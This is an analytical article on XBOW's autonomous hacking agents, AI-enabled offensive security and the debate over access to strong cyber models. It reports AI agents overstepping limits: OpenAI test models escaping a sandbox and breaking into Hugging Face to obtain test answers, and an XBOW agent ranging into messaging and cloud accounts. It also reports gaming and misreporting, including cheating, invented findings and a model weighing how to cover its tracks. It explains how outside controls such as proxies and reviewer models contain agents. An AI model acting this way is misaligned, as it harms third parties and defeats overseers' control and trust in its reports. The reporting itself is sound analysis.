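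The companies' ratings, as Waisman reported them, mostly support Prins, since two-thirds were medium or low. They support Koran less well, because a common type of flaw can still be serious depending on where it is. XBOW found a previously unknown cross-site scripting flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product for remote access to company networks, and the flaw affected more than 2,000 machines.

Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, a rival bounty platform, objected that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are "relatively easy to test for, and easy to programmatically confirm". XBOW's design makes this almost inevitable, because it discards whatever a validator cannot confirm and so mainly reports the kinds of flaw for which somebody has been able to write one. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* described the same pattern across automated hackers, which did well on flaws with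 predictable inputs and outputs, while individual people still found most of the high-impact ones.

Several people also told CyberScoop that ranking a company against individuals was unfair. HackerOne agreed and split its ranking in two. Prins pointed out that XBOW had several people and venture capital behind it. XBOW was also spending more on running the agents than it earned in bounties, so first place did not yet show that automated bug hunting could pay for itself.

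### The Microsoft vulnerabilities

In March 2026 Microsoft credited XBOW with finding a critical vulnerability in its Devices Pricing Program, and two more in the Bing search engine followed. All three allowed remote code execution (RCE), so an attacker could run programs on Microsoft's servers over the internet. Microsoft rated each 9.8 out of 10 for severity. In *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW*, Waisman (2026) said XBOW's agents had worked without source code and that such findings take experienced researchers weeks.

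He withheld the technical details until Microsoft's fixes were in place, then described the Bing investigation that summer in XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images*. Bing lets people search with a picture, which it can fetch from a web address. When XBOW's system supplied an address, Bing fetched the file but returned an error. A tester could easily have stopped there, because the feature is meant to fetch pictures.

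The system instead sent a series of slightly different files and compared the responses to work out which program was reading them. Its first hypothesis, a flaw in how Bing read structured text, failed when the expected signs did not appear. Dozens of experiments later, the evidence pointed to an image converter. Some picture formats contain written instructions for drawing the image, and this converter could pass part of such a file to the operating system as a command. The two Bing vulnerabilities were two routes to that converter, one through a direct upload and the other through the fetched address. XBOW's harmless test commands ran with the highest privileges on several of Bing's live servers. (The third vulnerability was simpler: the pricing site accepted uploaded files that its server would then run.)

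XBOW's own validator almost rejected the Bing result. It was designed to recognise replies from Linux machines, but some of Bing's servers ran Windows, so it did not recognise that the commands had worked. Waisman wrote that "the investigation" widened the check to include Windows. He did not specify whether a person or the system made the change, which matters because he also wrote that there was "no human in the loop". The cross-site scripting validators had made the opposite error, accepting exploits that were not real.

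These findings counter the complaint about low impact. Microsoft, which was not selling XBOW's product, assigned the ratings and credited XBOW with all three findings. XBOW says the credit made it the only AI to reach the top ten of Microsoft's bounty ranking.

The evidence on difficulty is more mixed, because a severity rating measures how much harm a flaw could do, not how hard it was to find. Waisman stressed that none of the three was a new kind of bug, and that people had been attacking image converters in similar ways for a decade. He was impressed by the persistence needed to reach an old mistake from outside, through an error that looked ordinary. The record he published supports that, but no comparison supports his estimate that a human would need weeks. The vulnerabilities also still fit Ellis's description, because a program can easily confirm that a command has run if it knows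 what reply to expect. They provide little evidence about flaws in business logic.

XBOW soon had competition in this field. Microsoft announced that its own system of more than 100 AI agents had helped researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, four of them critical, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s agentic security system found four critical Windows RCE flaws*.

### Will human testers lose their work?

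De Moor's answer in 2024 was "Of course not". Waisman said much the same after the HackerOne campaign. He said XBOW "augments teams" by taking over routine work, so that people can look for new classes of vulnerability and for flaws specific to one application. That leaves to humans much of what Prins and Ellis said the agents could not do, so Waisman accepted a good part of their case. HackerOne and Bugcrowd had a business reason to defend human hackers, and XBOW had one to reassure the security teams it hoped to sell to.

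A better argument for his position is that companies have never tested most of their software properly. Human tests are expensive and infrequent, and usually come after the software is finished. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with XBOW* reported that nearly two-thirds of organisations running testing programmes said finding skilled people was their biggest difficulty. XBOW stopped pursuing the HackerOne ranking in August 2025 to concentrate on testing customers' software before release. By March 2026 it was preparing to build those tests into the automated process programmers use to check and publish their changes, and much of that work would be testing that nobody had been doing.

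The division of labour between people and AI has been changing, however. In November 2025 Waisman still left "the creative edge cases" and problems that need intuition to people. In his account of the Bing search the following summer, he described great researchers' instinct for noticing what others have overlooked, which he thought was usually persistence, and credited an AI system with it. XBOW had been blunter than Waisman in a March 2026 press release, saying that traditional human-led testing "cannot keep pace" with attackers who use AI.

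People and agents also worked together on harder problems. In 2026 the company reported that a single XBOW researcher, working with AI agents, had combined three vulnerabilities into a full attack on Google's Chrome browser and earned a $250,000 reward. This is augmentation in Waisman's sense, because the human still chose and steered the work.

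## Waisman's arguments about AI attackers

Since late 2025 Waisman has argued that companies need to run automated attacks on their own systems because attackers will soon do the same, and that anyone who proves their identity should be able to use powerful hacking models. He has also argued that when an AI agent exceeds its task, the fault lies in the system around the model. XBOW sells automated attack testing and announced a partnership with OpenAI in April 2026, so all three positions suit the company.

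### Automated attackers

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a spying campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company estimated that its programming agent, Claude Code, had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and gave it tasks that looked harmless individually. A handful of the break-ins succeeded.

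Waisman (2025) responded the next day in *Autonomous Offense IRL*. He wrote that agents that constantly retry and branch outpace the people sorting alerts, and that the attackers' use of one method across several industries implied they could reuse it. He argued that automation would make yesterday's "sophisticated APT" ordinary, referring to the advanced persistent threats he had mocked in 2010, and that occasional testing by people was therefore no longer enough. He also wrote that the agent had fired "thousands of requests per second". Anthropic had reported thousands of requests at the peak, at a rate of several operations per second. Waisman's figure was probably hundreds of times too high, though the reported rate is still too fast for a person.

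In Anthropic's account, people did more than the word "autonomous" suggests. Operators chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to breaking in, when to use stolen passwords and what to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for only two to ten minutes, but the operator made the important decisions in that time. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that were already public. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

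XBOW's own work suggests that the obstacle was temporary. Its agents also produced false reports, but its validators removed most of them. Attackers can build such checks too, and GTG-1002's system already confirmed some exploits by making the target send back a signal. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen, a consultancy, was urging the US to speed up its own AI offence and defence, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

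Waisman doubted that a Chinese state group was behind the campaign in Anthropic's report. He thought such a group was unlikely to rely on a standard Anthropic model, because it would know that Anthropic watches for attacks and learns from them. He assumed that capable states had already built their own systems, which left no trail. His doubt is reasonable, since the report gives no evidence for its attribution and Anthropic did detect the campaign and ban the accounts. But he assumes that the attackers would be careful. In 2010 he had himself described Chinese attackers who relied on luck, and the group that Trail of Bits studied managed with an unreliable exploit. A state group might likewise accept being noticed if it got what it wanted first. His doubt also does little to weaken his main argument, since the campaign would be more worrying if a less capable group had carried it out.

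By March 2026 he was warning of a "chaos phase". In the interview with theCUBE (2026), SiliconANGLE's video channel, he recalled that early in his career it took a couple of days to turn a flaw into an exploit. Protections like those he spent years defeating at Immunity then made exploits slower to write. He said that AI was now making them faster to write again, just as AI programming tools were producing far more code to attack, and that "we are not ready".

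The phrase came from de Moor, who wrote in *Security in 2026* (de Moor, 2026) that he had used it the year before. XBOW's *The Chaos Phase* explains that skilled people used to be scarce for attackers as well as defenders, so an elaborate attack was worthwhile only if it promised a large return. AI replaces those people with computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. XBOW predicted 24 months of unprecedented break-ins, after which defenders who adopted AI would overtake attackers. Its evidence was weaker than its reasoning, because it cited a 4,151% rise in phishing along with record thefts of patient data, but phishing works by deceiving people, and testing a web application does nothing to stop it.

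Critics of this view mostly agree that attackers gain from AI. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) predicts that AI will give average criminals "an outsized advantage" but will also benefit defenders, starting with vulnerability researchers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 likely effects and concludes that no single answer covers them, because AI will improve some parts of attack and defence and hinder others. XBOW's forecast of an eventual recovery is compatible with both. The disagreement is over whether defenders will fall badly behind in the meantime, and whether attack testing is what they lack.

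There is now good evidence that the interval is shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

That result supports Waisman's warning better than his remedy. Firefox's developers had already found and fixed those flaws, so more attack testing would not have protected anyone, but faster updates would have. His remedy is better suited to a company's own web applications, because the company can fix the flaws it finds and deploy the fixes itself. It might also have helped against GTG-1002, because the group relied overwhelmingly on free, standard testing tools that its victims could have run on their own systems.

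The forecast of record break-ins is harder to judge. Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) described a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". The timing fits XBOW's 24-month forecast. But these were disclosures of vulnerabilities, not break-ins, and Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working. That same week, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because it suspected a theft of billions, though Lambert noted the industry had a very long history of thefts.

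TheCUBE's Jon Oltsik raised the more practical objection that earlier products had promised automated attack testing, but the market had never developed. Waisman answered that language models now behaved like skilled human testers and found real zero-days in customers' applications. The three Microsoft flaws support his answer.

His advice to other CISOs was mostly traditional. He told theCUBE that every company is now an engineering company because even sales and marketing staff write code with AI tools. He said a CISO should therefore keep a full inventory, make safe settings the default, set limits within which staff can experiment, and test as fast as the engineers work. In the podcast that XBOW summarised later in 2026, he added that security teams need an accurate picture of where sensitive data is and how far a break-in could spread, to guide what agents test first.

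The most careful version of the argument came out of a 2026 RSAC conference panel with Waisman and Dave Aitel, Immunity's founder, who now works at OpenAI. XBOW's *The Next Six Months of Offensive Security*, a paper based on the panel, expects attackers to keep the same goals and broadly the same methods while the costs of attack change dramatically. That is easier to defend than Waisman's claim the previous November that adversaries could be "everywhere, all at once".

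### Access to the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and gave it to only about 40 organisations. Twelve of them belonged to Project Glasswing, whose members share what they learn from testing the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The same day Waisman and de Moor (2026), who had early access to GPT-5.5, reported in *GPT-5.5* that the model was about as good as Mythos at offensive security. They praised OpenAI for releasing it widely.

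They compared Anthropic's policy to vendor-sec, a mailing list from around the year 2000 where invited software makers and a few trusted researchers discussed vulnerabilities in secret until fixes were ready. They said details leaked anyway, so the secrecy left users exposed to flaws that attackers could know about and most users did not. They expected restricting models to cause the same problem. Other companies would rediscover or copy the ability, and in the meantime a regional hospital or a firm with a part-time security lead would have no access to it.

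The comparison is weaker than they made it sound. A vulnerability is information that nobody can take back once it leaks, while a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut them off. Waisman's own career also suggests that they were wrong to write that the old debate over full disclosure had "settled the point" against private clubs. It is normal practice to privately tell the people who can fix a flaw a short time before the public, and he did so with both the Realtek and the Bing flaws.

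The hospital example is a better argument, but it supports both sides. A hospital mostly runs other companies' software, so it benefits if those companies get Mythos first and fix their products. It also has its own systems and settings that no supplier will check, and it needs a tool or a tester for those.

Waisman and de Moor wanted access to depend on the kind of identity check that banks make on new customers, "not invitations". They also proposed limits on obvious misuse and records that would let a provider trace abuse, and they compared the arrangement to gun licensing. They wrote that GPT-5.5 was open to everyone in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, but also that every user was a registered company. These claims can't both be true, because ChatGPT is a consumer product.

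Two weeks later it became clearer how much OpenAI was holding back. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access:

| Version | Who could use it | Response to a request for an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users | Refused to write one for a published vulnerability |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Vetted defenders | Wrote one and tried it on a practice system, but refused to use it on a live target |
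| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | Prepared an attack on a live target for authorised testing |

OpenAI had trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. Penetration testing, which XBOW automates, fell in the most restricted level. The public had therefore received the model without much of the ability that the argument was about, and OpenAI's policy was closer to Anthropic's than Waisman and de Moor had implied. The policies still differed in that companies could apply to OpenAI for a less restricted version, which Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* described as a more open approach. This part of OpenAI's policy agrees with the principle in Waisman and de Moor's post.

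The argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, "a preparation time". Until an open-weight model catches up, defenders can use the closed models to find and repair flaws. Once one does, its maker cannot monitor it, ban a user or withdraw it.

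As Waisman and de Moor said, a rival matched Mythos within weeks. That gave defenders less time than Anthropic had expected. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, Anthropic had thought it would take six to 18 months for another company to release a model as good at hacking. AISI tested Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance with so few runs.

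Mythos then regained part of its lead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 runs. Both networks were undefended and the models already had access when they started, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what would happen to a well-guarded company.

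OpenAI was also restricting the use of GPT-5.5, so its release did not end the defenders' head start. An open-weight model of the same strength would end it. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an October study for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made.

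These estimates support Waisman and de Moor's view that any exclusive lead is brief. They equally weaken the case for the alternative, because anyone can run a downloaded model without proving their identity. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Such models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

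So both policies have perhaps half a year to work. That is enough time for a large software maker to fix many flaws, but little time for all its customers to install the fixes. It therefore makes sense to start with the makers of widely used software and then admit identified defenders quickly, before the open-weight models arrive. Waisman and de Moor were right to press for admitting defenders, but they gave too little credit to starting with the software makers.

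### When an agent exceeds its task

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test.

Waisman objected to the idea that the models had gone rogue. In *The OpenAI and Hugging Face Incident*, he argued that a capable model given a goal and room to act will do whatever the goal rewards, "not whatever you quietly hoped it would do". OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. In his view, the problem was running such a model without a system around it.

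He was referring to XBOW's system. Instructions to be careful work only if the agent follows them, so XBOW also puts controls outside the agent. A separate model reviews each action before it reaches the target. All traffic passes through a proxy, a relay that records it and blocks any sent to addresses the customer has not authorised. Waisman calls the instructions to the agent "soft scoping" and the block "hard scoping", and wants both.

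He would also choose a goal that the agent can reach without doing harm. An agent could prove that a website lets outsiders send commands to its database by copying the list of users, but the test would then leak customers' data. XBOW's agents instead use the timing of the replies to show that the database ran their commands, without copying the data.

XBOW had already had a smaller incident. In the first laboratory trial of a feature built to show how much damage an intruder could do after getting in, the team "forgot to turn safety on". The agent found a way in, collected passwords and carried on into a workplace messaging service and cloud accounts, because nobody had told it to stop. Waisman presented this as proof that XBOW had expected such behaviour and kept it in the laboratory. The incident also shows the weakness of relying on outside controls, since people have to remember to switch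 them on.

OpenAI also had an outside control, an isolated test environment, and the models got through it. Waisman accepted that a determined model will probe its barriers, and said that designers must assume the model may attack them. But then the barriers have to improve at least as fast as the models, and he gave no reason to expect that they will.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* answers the argument most directly. The post first lists the excuses, including the missing safeguards and the fact that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. It then argues that a model that does what it was told in a way its makers never wanted is what researchers have long meant by misalignment. Their standard thought experiment is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the world into them. The post attributes the problem to training, in which companies reward models for completing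 tasks and the models come to pursue success beyond what anyone intended. It also cites an earlier case in which Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words suggested that the model was considering how to cover its tracks.

Other researchers took positions between these two. In *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said that the models had followed their assigned goal in an unexpected way and had shown no sign of pretending to pursue one goal while pursuing another. He considered such deception the more serious worry. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who co-founded the safety non-profit LawZero, said recent models were misaligned far more often than earlier ones and more inclined to "cheat, lie, and scheme". The evaluation group METR had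 found that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently measure its abilities.

Waisman and his critics describe the event in much the same way but disagree about whether the drive to succeed at any cost is a fixed property of capable models, which operators must contain, or a fault that developers should train out. Waisman wrote that XBOW had measured aggression rising again with every new model in the previous couple of months. He published no figures, but this observation favours the critics, because if some models are more aggressive than others, the model is part of the problem and its maker may be able to change it.

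His view works best for a company like XBOW, which wants an inventive attacker and employs people to build the barriers around it. In March 2026, when theCUBE asked about OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, Waisman said he was more worried than excited, because people with little technical knowledge were setting up such agents and giving them "access that we have never seen before". His view works less well for those users because they have no proxy and no second model reviewing each action. Unless someone else supplies the controls, their safety depends largely on how the model behaves.
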